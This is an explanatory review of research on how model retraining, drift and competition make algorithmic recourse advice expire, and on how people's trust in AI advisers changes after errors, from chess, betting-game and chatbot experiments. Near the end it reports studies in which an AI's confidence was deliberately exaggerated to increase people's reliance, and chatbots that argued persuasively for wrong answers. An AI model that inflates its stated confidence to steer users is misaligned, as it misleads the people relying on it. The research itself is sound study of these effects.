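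The school figures deserve the least weight, because the datasets are tiny and a model trained in Kuwait would not be used on students in Jordan. The experiments also lack a comparison with a model retrained on a fresh sample from the same period, so some of the invalidation may come from retraining itself rather than from a change in the data.

### Why cheap advice is fragile

The results are probably this extreme because a search for the smallest change stops as soon as it crosses the model's dividing line, so all the advice ends up just on the approval side. Nearly all of it fails if retraining moves the line slightly against the applicants, and none of it fails if the line moves the other way.

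Rawal and colleagues worked out the share that fails when a straight dividing line moves against the applicants by a distance δ. They assumed that the distances by which advice overshoots the old line follow an exponential distribution, in which small overshoots are the most common. The share is then

$$1-e^{-\rho\delta}$$

where 1/ρ is the average overshoot. If the advice overshoots by 1 thousand on average and the requirement rises by 2, about 86% of it fails. With an average overshoot of 4, only 39% fails, but the applicants have had to earn 3 thousand more. Advice that costs less to follow is more likely to expire, and most methods deliberately look for the cheapest.

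The researchers used synthetic data to test larger shifts. Each case had two inputs, drawn from bell curves centred on zero, and the outcome was favourable if their sum was at least zero. In one version, the researchers changed the weight of the second input in this rule by up to 60% in either direction. In the other, they kept the rule and moved the averages of both inputs. Larger shifts generally invalidated more advice, up to 100%, but the advice remained valid when the averages moved downwards.

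The version with moving averages is pure covariate shift, so the correct rule never changed. Any advice that became invalid must have done so because the two fitted models placed the decision boundary in slightly different places. Both models were more than 99% accurate, which is enough for almost any purpose, but not for telling applicants exactly how much they need to change.

### When following the advice changes the model

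König and colleagues studied advice that stops working because people follow it. In their example, a company uses a model to choose whom to interview for a programming job. The model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company could tell a rejected applicant to get a degree or to post code more often. A degree teaches skills, but GitHub activity is mostly a by-product of having them, and software can fake it. If many applicants fake it, a refitted model will stop using GitHub activity, and posting more code will no longer help applicants get an interview.

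The researchers tested this with a model of college admissions that predicts first-year grades. They refitted the model on data of which a third came from people who had followed the advice. Acceptance among those people fell by nearly 80% when the advice came from either of two standard methods, but did not fall when it came from a method that recommends only changes that improve a person's actual qualifications. The drop was this large partly because the researchers made the by-product easier to change than the cause.

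Advice can expire even when following it makes some applicants qualified. In another of their examples, half of all applicants have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified. The company rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, who tend to be less able to work independently. If they all get degrees, only about 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data for refitting, 43% of the degree-holders in it are qualified. The new model requires at least a 50% chance of being qualified, so it rejects everyone with a degree, including people the old model would have accepted.

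### Why nobody can compute one person's future

De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, asked what happens if the model stays fixed and only the applicants' circumstances change. In their causal model, each input at a given time is a function of its causes, such as earlier income or current education, plus a random term for everything nobody observed:

$$X_i^t=f_i^t(\text{causes of }X_i^t)+U_i^t$$

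The function can change over time to account for trends such as inflation. An action takes effect after a delay τ. For example, someone who enrols on a course now may get the degree in three years. The advice has to work at time t + τ, after the other inputs have changed.

An analyst can answer a question about the past despite the random term. Suppose an applicant's predicted income, based on its causes, was 43 and the applicant actually earned 45. The random term was then +2, and the analyst can keep it at +2 while calculating what the same person would have earned with a degree. Next year's random term can't be determined from today's records because it has not happened yet. De Toni and colleagues prove that the future result of an action for a particular individual can be recovered only if the random terms have zero variance, meaning that chance plays no part.

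Suppose an applicant's income would stay at 45 on average, but random events move it up or down with a standard deviation of 3. Adding 5, as advised, brings the average to 50, so about half the people who follow the advice will still fall short. For a 90% chance of reaching 50, the applicant must add about 8.8. If the random changes build up over four years, the standard deviation doubles to 6 and the applicant must add about 12.7.

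Advice for a group of similar people is still possible, because it only has to work on average. The best advice today remains the best later if the population is stable, but not if it follows a trend. For example, a fixed safety margin of 3 covers a decline of 1 a year for only three years. De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, some combination of trend and delay will make the advice fail. Giving new advice at each rejection does not solve the problem, because the new advice also takes time to carry out.

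Their alternative sets the margin by forecasting. The program uses a model of the trend to generate many possible versions of the applicant at the chosen future date. It finds the version for which the current advice fails worst, adjusts the advice to help that version, and repeats until the advice works for all of them. A penalty on effort limits how much the applicant has to do. The program needs the delay specified in advance and, above all, a good estimate of how the inputs will change.

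To test this, the researchers added artificial trends to three datasets and learned the causal relationships from the first 50 time steps. On the loan data, the time-aware advice worked for 82% of people at step 50, compared with 92% for the best alternatives. By step 100 it worked for 72%, compared with 39% for the best alternative. The time-aware advice included raising income, which was subject to the trend, while the other methods' advice did not.

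The 72% average comes from ten runs with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. That is close to the maximum possible for such an average, so the method probably succeeded almost completely in some runs and failed almost completely in others. On the income data, it had no real advantage at step 100 (96% against 97%). On the reoffending data, it was ahead at steps 60 and 70 but behind by step 100 (78% against 87%), because the program had underestimated the trend. The method outperformed all the alternatives when it had perfect knowledge of the trend, which no lender has. De Toni and colleagues could not test the method on real people who reapplied, because banks keep such records private.

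### Too many followers for too few places

Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated a competition for ten places in each of 50 rounds, starting with 100 applicants. The ten highest scorers won places, and everyone else received advice on how to reach the latest cut-off. Between 8 and 12 newcomers arrived each round. The researchers looked at people who had acted on advice and reached the previous cut-off, and called the share who then won a place "recourse reliability". If 12 people reach that cut-off and three newcomers score higher than them, only seven of the 12 can win places, so the reliability is 58%.

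In one version, people who acted on the advice matched the old cut-off exactly. The cut-off hardly moved, yet the advice's reliability fell close to zero when it was easy to follow and at least nine newcomers arrived per round, because many applicants with identical scores were competing for the same few places. A stable cut-off therefore did not show that the advice still worked. In another version, people made uneven progress and could overshoot. When fewer newcomers arrived than there were places, the cut-off fell over time, so the advice was reliable but people had worked harder than necessary.

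*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) made the simulation more realistic by letting applicants become discouraged and leave, find some changes harder than others, and wait several rounds before reapplying. Advice aimed at the latest cut-off was reliable only about 40% of the time. The researchers trained a program by trial and error to set a higher target that would remain sufficient for a chosen number of rounds. Its advice could reach 95% reliability, but as the period grew from one round to five, fewer people managed to make the advised changes and reapply. The program learned to set these targets in a simulation, and there is no mathematical proof that they will remain sufficient for the promised period.

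The newest study, *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026), separates the effect of competition from that of retraining. It kept the scoring model fixed and moved only the cut-off, so that the same share of people was accepted after everyone had acted. Following advice aimed at the old cut-off took effort but barely raised acceptance above what people would have achieved by doing nothing. If 40 of 100 people get a place, at most 40 of the 60 rejected can succeed later, and only by displacing everyone who was accepted before.

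Jabbari's program chooses whom to advise and what score they should aim for. In one synthetic test, advising every eligible person instead of a selected group raised the average effort by half, from 0.148 to 0.223, but raised acceptance only from 13.9% to 14.4%. Most of the extra effort went into attempts that failed. However, selection can benefit groups unequally. On US income data, where Jabbari had not required the program to treat men and women equally, it advised about 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women, and men's acceptance rose by about twice as much as women's.

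These results apply best to university places or a fixed lending budget. A bank that lends to anyone below a certain risk of default has no fixed number of loans to give, so one applicant's improvement need not harm another.

### Who pays for each remedy

Robust advice adds a safety margin, such as telling the applicant to reach 55 instead of 50. The extra effort is wasted if the requirement stays at 50, and some people who would have met the easier target will give up. *ElliCE* (2026), a method of this kind, looks for advice that holds across all the models that fit the data almost equally well. This protects applicants if a bank replaces its model with a similar one, but does not guarantee that the advice will hold if a recession changes who repays. When places are limited, a margin also protects applicants less, because everyone who follows the advice helps to raise the cut-off.

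Advice with an expiry date requires less effort from applicants but leaves them with the risk that it won't work. Fonseca and colleagues suggest giving applicants a deadline and their chance of success if they make the changes by then. The lender has to estimate that chance and check it against the outcomes of people who reapply, because a stated 80% chance can become miscalibrated like any other probability. A short deadline is also of little use to someone whose best option is a three-year degree.

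A lender that promises to honor its advice takes on the risk that its model will change. The 2017 paper that introduced counterfactual advice suggested that lenders either keep using the old model for a rejected applicant or sign a contract to approve them if they meet the terms within a set period. Under such a contract, the applicant who reached 50 would get the loan even though the new model requires 52. If 1,000 people hold promises and their default rate has risen from 8% to 12%, the lender faces 40 more defaults than it planned for. Borrowers may suffer too, since some will receive loans they cannot repay. Advice that improves people's real ability to repay, as König and colleagues recommend, would make the promise cheaper to keep.

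Ferrario and Loi doubt that banks could manage such contracts if hundreds of customers asked for advice every six months, and they do not think banks can simply stop retraining. They propose using the bank's past advice when it retrains, so that the new model learns to approve the people who followed it. This builds the promise into the model, but it also trains the model on outcomes that nobody has observed. If the advice was out of date because borrowers on 50 now default more often, the model would underestimate their risk.

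When the number of places is fixed, each promised place leaves one fewer for other applicants. If a university has 100 places and has promised 30 of them, it can offer only 70 to everyone else, however good this year's candidates are. If it has promised 150, it must break its promise to at least 50 people.

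## Chess players whose AI adviser suddenly got worse

A rejected applicant may wait a year to find out that a bank's advice is no longer valid, but someone who consults an AI adviser on every decision and sees each result immediately could notice within a few decisions that the advice has got worse. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, studied how such changes affect people's confidence and their willingness to follow the advice.

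One hundred people who knew the rules of chess each solved 30 chess puzzles with an AI adviser. For half the players, the adviser was right 80% of the time on the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time on the last ten. The other half had the bad adviser first and the good one afterwards. Nobody told the players about the change.

*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. On each puzzle, the player chose a move, saw the adviser's suggestion, and then made a final move. The screen showed whether the final move was advantageous or disadvantageous, but gave no feedback on the first choice. The player then answered "How good are you in making good chess moves?" and the same question about the AI, each on a five-point scale.

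A good suggestion was the best move according to Stockfish, a strong chess program. A bad one was the seventh-best move, which always left the player at a disadvantage. All the puzzles were checkmate in four moves, to keep the difficulty similar. To the players, the change resembled the bank's concept drift because the puzzles and suggestions looked the same as before. But a fall from 80% to 20% is much larger than most drift.

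The players had a reason to pay attention. They gained five points for a good final move and lost five for a bad one. They won a prize if they finished with more than 40 points, which required at least 20 good moves. A player in the falling group who accepted every suggestion would have made about 18 good moves.

### Blaming oneself for the adviser's mistakes

Chong and colleagues report that players' self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. Players often blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes, which led to what the researchers call a vicious cycle. A player accepts a bad suggestion, loses points, concludes that they are bad at chess, and becomes more willing to accept the next suggestion.

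The feedback made this mistake easy to make. Players who gave up a good first choice for the adviser's bad move learned that the move was disadvantageous, but not that their own choice would have won points. Players who rejected a suggestion usually didn't find out whether it was right. Players also rated themselves immediately after the feedback, before they rated the AI, which may have encouraged them to look for the fault in themselves.

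Some loss of self-confidence was reasonable, since accepting a bad move is a mistake. The researchers changed the adviser's accuracy but did not assign players to high or low self-confidence, so the link between self-confidence and acceptance is weaker evidence of cause and effect than "determined" suggests.

Confidence in the AI mattered more in other tasks. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* describes the chess study alongside a related one, in which people designed trusses (frameworks of bars, as in a bridge) with an AI's help. The designers' confidence in the AI changed when it performed badly but not when it performed well. Their self-confidence fell whenever the AI's accuracy changed, even when it improved. Both kinds of confidence affected whether they accepted the AI's suggestions, but in opposite directions.

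*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports nearly the reverse of the chess result. Its 240 participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, and their decisions to use the AI's answer depended mainly on how accurate they thought the AI was. The abstract reports that self-confident people relied on the AI less when beliefs about its accuracy were held constant, but the introduction reports no such effect.

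Advice can also raise self-confidence. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip, and randomly gave some of them an AI's plan. Those who received it became more confident in the AI and in themselves. The researchers had removed an important step from each plan, and people who relied on the AI often didn't notice. The result probably differs from the chess study's because the planners got no feedback about the missing step before they rated their confidence.

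### How far performance fell

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalyzed the chess data to measure how well people's decisions held up after the adviser got worse. In the falling group, 69.6% of final moves were good on puzzles 11 to 20. On the five puzzles after the change, 20.8% were good, about what players would have scored by accepting every suggestion. On the last five puzzles, 32.8% were good.

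Players chose their first moves before seeing any advice. If the later puzzles had been harder or the players had grown tired, these moves should have become worse too. Liu found no comparable break in them, so the fall came from the advice.

Liu then measured recovery by dividing performance after the change by performance before it. The group's two later figures are 30% and 47% of its 69.6% baseline, so on average the players kept 38.5% of their earlier performance. Liu counted a player as recovered if they got back to at least 90% of their own baseline on the last five puzzles. Only four of the 48 players included (8.3%) did. Liu left out players whose baseline was below 30%, because dividing by a small number gives unstable results.

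This test was hard to pass because the baseline comes from a period when the adviser was usually right. A player could adapt perfectly to the bad adviser and still fall short. Suppose a player finds a good move 40% of the time unaided and can always tell good suggestions from bad. If the adviser is right 20% of the time, the player gets those puzzles right and 40% of the others, or 52% in total. To regain 90% of a 69.6% baseline, they would need about 63%. A player who judged the advice perfectly would be likely to reach that only if they were right more than 53% of the time unaided.

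The window was also only five puzzles long, so scores could change only in steps of 20 percentage points, and a player with a 70% baseline needed four out of five to reach it. The group's improvement from 20.8% to 32.8% is larger than chance differences between players would explain, but the two figures come from different sets of five puzzles. If the last five were easier or happened to include more good suggestions, some of the improvement did not come from learning. Still, nothing in the figures suggests that the vicious cycle kept making the average player worse.

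Part of the fall was unavoidable, because the players lost the benefit of good advice. Separating this loss from the harm done by bad advice requires comparing the same person's answers before and after seeing the advice. Liu did this with data from two other studies, each of which included five wrong suggestions among 24. In a task about art, people were right on 51.2% of the cases with wrong advice before they saw it and on 34.0% afterwards. Among dermatologists judging skin conditions, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9%.

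Teaching people to resist advice would have a drawback too. In the art study, the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

Chong and colleagues recommend helping people judge their own abilities more accurately, but this may not be enough. In a logical-reasoning study that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial reduced errors in self-assessment by about a third among people who had misjudged themselves, yet participants were no better at reaching the right answer when the AI was wrong.

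### Why trust lags behind reliability

A user can reason correctly and still be slow to notice a change. Suppose a system gives 180 right answers out of 200, then 12 out of the next 20. A user who weights all the answers equally will still estimate its accuracy at 87% (192 out of 220). If the system continues to be right 60% of the time, that estimate won't fall to 75% until 200 answers after the change.

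The last 20 answers alone give an estimate of 60%, with a standard error of 11 points, so the true figure could easily be 50% or 70%. It is much less likely to still be 90%, because a system that reliable would get 12 or fewer right out of 20 only about once in 2,400 times. The recent answers are therefore good evidence that something has changed, but they give only a rough estimate of how reliable the system is now.

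Biswas and colleagues compared their participants with a standard formula for learning a success rate:

$$\text{estimate}=\frac{S\,p_0+c}{S+c+w}$$

Here p₀ is the user's starting belief, c and w are the numbers of right and wrong answers seen since then, and S is the number of past answers the starting belief counts for. For the long-time user, p₀ is 0.9 and S is 200, which gives 87%. A newcomer who also starts at 90% but has an S of only 10 ends up at 70% after the same 20 answers. The most experienced users can therefore be the slowest to notice that a system has become unreliable.

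The formula assumes that the system's reliability never changes. A chess player who followed it and learned whether each suggestion was good would have seen 16 good ones in the first 20 and about two in the last ten. The player would then have estimated the adviser's accuracy at 60%, three times the true figure by that point.

A user can learn faster by giving older evidence less weight, as the running attributions for streams of data do. Each time a new answer arrives, the user multiplies the weight of each earlier answer by a number γ, slightly below 1. The estimate is the weighted share of right answers.

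The table shows the result for the same 220 answers, assuming the errors are evenly spread within each period. The last column gives each estimate's typical error while the system is still right 90% of the time.

| How the user weighs the evidence | Estimate after the 20 new answers | Typical error before the change |
|---|---|---|
| All answers equally | 87% | 2 points |
| Forgetting, γ = 0.95 | 71% | 5 points |
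| Forgetting, γ = 0.90 | 64% | 7 points |
| Last 20 answers only | 60% | 7 points |

A user who forgets old evidence faster will detect a real change sooner, but is also more likely to lose trust in a good system after a few unlucky errors. The best rate of forgetting depends on how often the system's reliability changes. A timely warning could help users know when to discount their old evidence. Real users don't follow any of these rules exactly, and a brief fault can reduce their trust more than the system's overall record would justify.

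### Belief reports that did not move

The 240 people in the study by Biswas and colleagues did ten trials of each of the three tasks. On each trial, they saw an AI answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task, so the study measures how people learn about reliability rather than how they respond to drift.

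On average, people changed their reported beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula prescribes. They also carried beliefs over from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. If someone's belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

The same researchers later reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) and found that 67.3% of the 7,200 reports did not change after feedback. The slope of reported changes against the changes prescribed by the formula was 0.494 overall, where 1 would mean full agreement, and 0.949 among the reports that changed. The overall slope of about one half therefore seems to combine many reports that did not change with a smaller number that changed by about the right amount.

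Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people ignore most feedback and learn almost perfectly from the rest, because a report may stay the same even when the belief behind it has changed. Suppose someone follows the formula exactly, starting with a belief of 80% that carries as much weight as ten past answers. A right answer raises the belief to 81.8%, and a wrong one lowers it to 72.7%. If they round to the nearest five, their report stays at 80 after a right answer and drops to 75 after a wrong one. Since the AI is usually right in this example, the report will usually stay at 80 after the first answer, even though the person learns from every answer.

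The slope of 0.949 is also a misleading measure of learning, because it excludes every trial on which the report did not change. For example, the formula might prescribe a fall of 2.5 points on each of four trials, while someone's belief falls by only 1.25 points each time. If they leave the slider alone until the total reaches five points, they move it by five on the fourth trial. Only that trial is counted, so they seem to learn at twice the prescribed rate when they actually learn at half the prescribed rate.

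People were more likely to change their reports when the feedback was further from their current belief, which is also compatible with rounding. Rounding alone does not explain why they were somewhat more likely to change their reports after the AI made a mistake than after an equally surprising right answer. People may also have left the slider alone because they were tired or had no incentive to report small changes.

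Rounding is probably only part of the explanation. Some participants never changed their reports during the 30 trials, although the feedback contradicted their beliefs as strongly as it contradicted everyone else's. Their reported beliefs were about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy at both the start and end of a task, while the other participants reduced their average error from about 31 points to 21. The participants who never changed their reports may have failed to learn, or they may have learned and not bothered to report it.

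The researchers also fitted 18 possible learning rules to each person's ten reports in each task. "Never update" fit best in 35.5% of the 656 cases they could classify, more than any other rule. But when they simulated people who followed that rule, the procedure identified it only 60% of the time. Ten reports are too few to distinguish users who never update from users who round their answers.

This means that when an organisation surveys its staff about an AI system, unchanged trust scores after a run of errors are hard to interpret. Records of how often staff follow the system's advice would help, although Lee and See pointed out that behaviour is not a direct measure of trust either.

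### Learning requires finding out who was right

The chess players learned the result of every final move. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people don't get such feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to see how much influence the chatbot still had.

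When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants had not learned to tell the two apart. Reliance tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

A chatbot that is always wrong is unusually easy to recognise once someone reveals the correct answers. If a system's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, a user who checks all of 20 answers will find about four errors instead of two, but a user who checks only one in five will find, on average, less than one error both before and after the drop.

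## A question-answering system that was confidently wrong five times

Half of the chess players had an adviser that got worse and stayed that way. A fault can also be brief, as when an engineer quickly repairs a broken data feed. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examines how people use a system after such a fault ends.

The experiment was a betting game with 60 questions. In each round, the player saw a question, the system's answer and its stated confidence. The player judged whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on that judgement. The screen then showed whether the system had been right, and the player won or lost the bet.

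In an early version with real trivia questions, players looked up the answers to win more money, so the researchers had ChatGPT invent questions that nobody could answer. The system was also simulated by a program that decided at random whether each answer counted as right and what confidence to show. Players had almost nothing except that confidence to judge each answer by.

| Kind of answer | Share right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
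|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70% | 45–85% | 20–55% |
| Confidently wrong | 0% | – | 70–100% |
| Hesitantly right | 100% | 10–40% | – |

A control group of 39 people saw only normal answers. Another 30 people saw ten normal answers, five confidently wrong ones, and then 45 normal ones. Another 40 people saw five hesitantly right answers in place of the confidently wrong ones.

People who saw the confidently wrong answers bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89%. After the fault they earned 4.0 cents per question, while the group with hesitantly right answers earned 4.2 and the control group earned 5.2.

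The 78% probably includes the five faulty questions, which most players presumably misjudged. The same group's accuracy was 86% up to question 40 and 90% after that, so the lasting damage to people's judgement was smaller than it appears from the 78% alone.

### How five errors spoil a useful rule

With normal answers, anything above 55% confidence was right and anything below 45% was wrong. A player who accepted every answer above 45% would have judged about 91% of answers correctly. The control group scored 92% later in the game, so they had in effect found this rule.

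By question 10, a typical player had seen about five answers with more than 55% confidence, all of them right. During the fault, the next five answers were also confident but wrong, so only about half of the confident answers had now been right. Fixing a system does not immediately correct how people use it. Nothing on the screen showed that the fault was over, and for someone who weighted all the evidence equally, the share of confident answers that were right would have recovered to only 68% after ten more questions and 85% by the end of the game.

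Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, model this learning in more detail. Their 200 participants each judged 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and found out the truth each time. In the model, a person mentally adjusts the stated confidence with the formula statisticians use to recalibrate risk scores. The formula's intercept is the person's baseline trust, and its slope is how strongly they respond to the stated confidence. Each time the person learns the truth, both change in proportion to how wrong their estimate was.

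Suppose someone starts out taking a question-answering system's confidence at face value, then sees it give five wrong answers in a row, each with 90% confidence. If they learn at the average rates that Li and Steyvers estimated for people using an overconfident AI, they will think the next answer given with 90% confidence has only a 42% chance of being right. They will think an answer given with 70% confidence has only a 24% chance, although they haven't seen any mistakes at that level. Three right answers at 70% confidence would raise this second estimate to 55%, so they would accept such answers again but still be unsure of them.

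People can learn to allow for overconfidence if it is constant. In the same experiment, the share of correct judgements about an overconfident AI rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same level as with an AI that was not overconfident. People found it much harder to learn that high confidence meant a wrong answer, and 44% of those in that condition still scored 60% or less in the last 20 trials. The betting game briefly reversed the link between confidence and correctness in this way and then restored it, so players had to change their minds twice.

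### Judgement recovered but bets did not

Dhuliawala and colleagues repeated the experiment with one to nine confidently wrong answers and 27 to 39 people per group. Bets and earnings are in cents.

| Wrong answers | Earnings per question | Average bet, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
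| 0 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 92% | 6.8 | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 87% | 6.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 84% | 5.9 | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 86% | 5.3 | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 80% | 5.5 | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 72% | 5.8 | 84% |

A single wrong answer did not significantly lower players' bets. Five wrong answers lowered them by about 1.4 cents compared with the same players' earlier bets, and more than five did not lower them further. After five or more errors, players' judgement improved later in the game, but their bets hardly changed.

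This caution cost players money. They bet on their own judgement, so they could bet the full 10 cents even when they expected the system to be wrong. To win as much as possible, they should have bet the full amount whenever they thought they were more likely right than wrong. After question 40, the bets and judgements in the table imply that the control group earned about 5.7 cents per question and the group with five errors earned about 4.2. If the second group had bet as much as the control group, it would have earned about 5.4, so by this rough calculation its smaller bets account for about four-fifths of the difference.

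### Overconfidence, underconfidence and the ECE

Confidently wrong answers did more damage than hesitantly right ones, although the difference in earnings was only 0.2 cents per question. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared each group with the control group but did not report a test comparing the two groups with each other. They suggest that people are more forgiving of an underconfident adviser than of an overconfident one, as research on human advisers has found.

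A simpler reason may be that high confidence was more common than low confidence. About half of all normal answers had more than 55% confidence, and only about a fifth had less than 45%. A player who stopped believing high confidence therefore lost guidance on far more questions than one who stopped believing low confidence. Outside the game, the consequences can differ even more. A doctor who believes a confident wrong diagnosis may harm a patient, while a correct diagnosis given with low confidence may only lead to another test.

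The expected calibration error (ECE) counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally. Suppose ten of a system's 100 answers have 90% confidence and only five of them are right. This adds 0.04 to the ECE. Ten answers with 50% confidence, of which nine are right, also add 0.04. But a user who accepts everything above 70% confidence will accept five wrong answers in the first case and reject nine right ones in the second. The ECE also doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so five errors in a row count the same as five spread over a year.

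In the betting game, the ECE was 0.29 for the control group, 0.28 with five confidently wrong answers and 0.30 with five hesitantly right ones. (Dhuliawala and colleagues report these figures as percentages, but the confidence ranges they used imply an ECE of about 0.27, not 0.27%.) The confident errors may have lowered the ECE slightly. The system's other confident answers were always right, so its confidence in them was too low, and adding errors brought its accuracy closer to its stated confidence.

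An ECE of 0.29 is also very high for answers the researchers call "calibrated". Normal answers with 60% confidence were right every time. The confidence was useful because it separated right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to discrimination than calibration. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people lose a useful signal, whether or not its percentages were accurate.

### Distrust spread to other questions

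In another version, 62 people saw a mix of trivia and mathematics questions, labelled by type, and the system was confidently wrong about only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Players noticed where the errors were, but more than half of the effect carried over to the type the system had handled normally throughout.

This matters because drift often affects only some cases. If a bank's model became unreliable for applicants with short credit histories, loan officers might also start to reject its good advice about everyone else. It is reasonable for distrust to spread somewhat if the same fault could affect both groups. Distrust could spread less where people have more experience of each kind of case, or more where nobody labels the cases by type.

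The game took less than seven minutes on average and involved only a few dollars. Players knew researchers were watching and learned the outcome immediately after every bet. Someone who uses a system once a week may forget their annoyance between uses or stop using it altogether. Real users also usually know something about the subject, so they can recognise some right answers without relying on the stated confidence.

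### When exaggerated confidence helps

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked people to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments, or a person's income level from census data. Participants answered, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then change their answer. The researchers modelled how people respond to advice and used that model to choose how much to exaggerate the confidence. In a follow-up with British participants on the painting and city tasks, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points compared with the original, roughly calibrated advice.

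Exaggerated confidence helped because people had been ignoring good advice, and it persuaded them to follow that advice more often. On paintings, people were right 64% of the time on their own and the adviser was right 90%, but people who saw the original advice were right only about 76% of the time.

The two studies are compatible because they gave people different feedback. Vodrahalli and colleagues told people that the advice was about 80% accurate but not which answers were right, so nobody could discover the exaggeration. Dhuliawala and colleagues showed players the truth after every answer, so they could learn from each error. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study how people adapt over time, and they say their method is not ready for practical use.

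Exaggerating an adviser's confidence is also risky if the adviser gets worse. In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 3.1 points when the adviser was right 85% of the time, but by only 0.7 points when it was right 75% of the time. If drift made the adviser less accurate than its users, exaggeration would presumably do harm.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found that an AI's advice helped people less when its confidence didn't match its accuracy. The AI was right 70% of the time. Its advice raised people's accuracy at recognising cities by 11.9 points when its average confidence matched its accuracy, but by only 7.2 points when its confidence was ten points too high and 6.5 points when it was ten points too low. Without feedback, only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI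 noticed that it was overconfident.

In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the miscalibration and gave them feedback. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, and they followed less of the AI's wrong advice. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, so their overall results did not significantly improve. Warning people about a system's confidence can therefore lead them to rely on it too little instead of too much.

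### Errors by generative AI

People sometimes react less strongly to errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the AI and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

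If participants expected the same success rates for themselves, the chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Its value fell by 20 cents while bids fell by only 6 cents, an example of what Lee and See call poor resolution. But participants had to write their own instructions for the AI, so they may have doubted their own skill as well. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones.

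The timing of errors may also matter. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people rated a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, and the third answer contained an error. Trust dropped immediately, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later. The researchers tried three remedies (confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, and user feedback) and found no difference between them. Since every participant received one of the three, the experiment doesn't show whether any of them is better than doing nothing. Trust also fell substantially after a single error in financial advice in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025).

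Other evidence is more mixed. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, trust fell during one series of cases but stayed fairly stable during another. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), users of language models described their experiences with invented facts, and 49% said their trust had not changed, while 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. One user had become suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before.

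Unlike the system in the betting game, a chatbot can argue for its answers. Jones and colleagues also tested one-line recommendations that were as unreliable as their always-wrong chatbot. With feedback, only 6% of people gave up a right answer they had been confident about after seeing these recommendations, compared with 21% after using the chatbot.

### Helping people use a repaired system

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested whether a system could respond to changes in its users' trust. Doctors and other participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated assistant and rated their trust in it after each one. When their trust was low, doctors rejected 68% of the assistant's correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% at other times.

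The researchers then had the assistant explain its answer only when a user's trust was below 5 out of 10. At those moments, users rejected its correct advice 13% to 31% less often, and their final decisions were 10% to 19% more accurate. Explaining every answer worked less well and made the doctors' decisions worse overall. A message saying that the AI was "thinking", shown for ten seconds before the advice, did not help.

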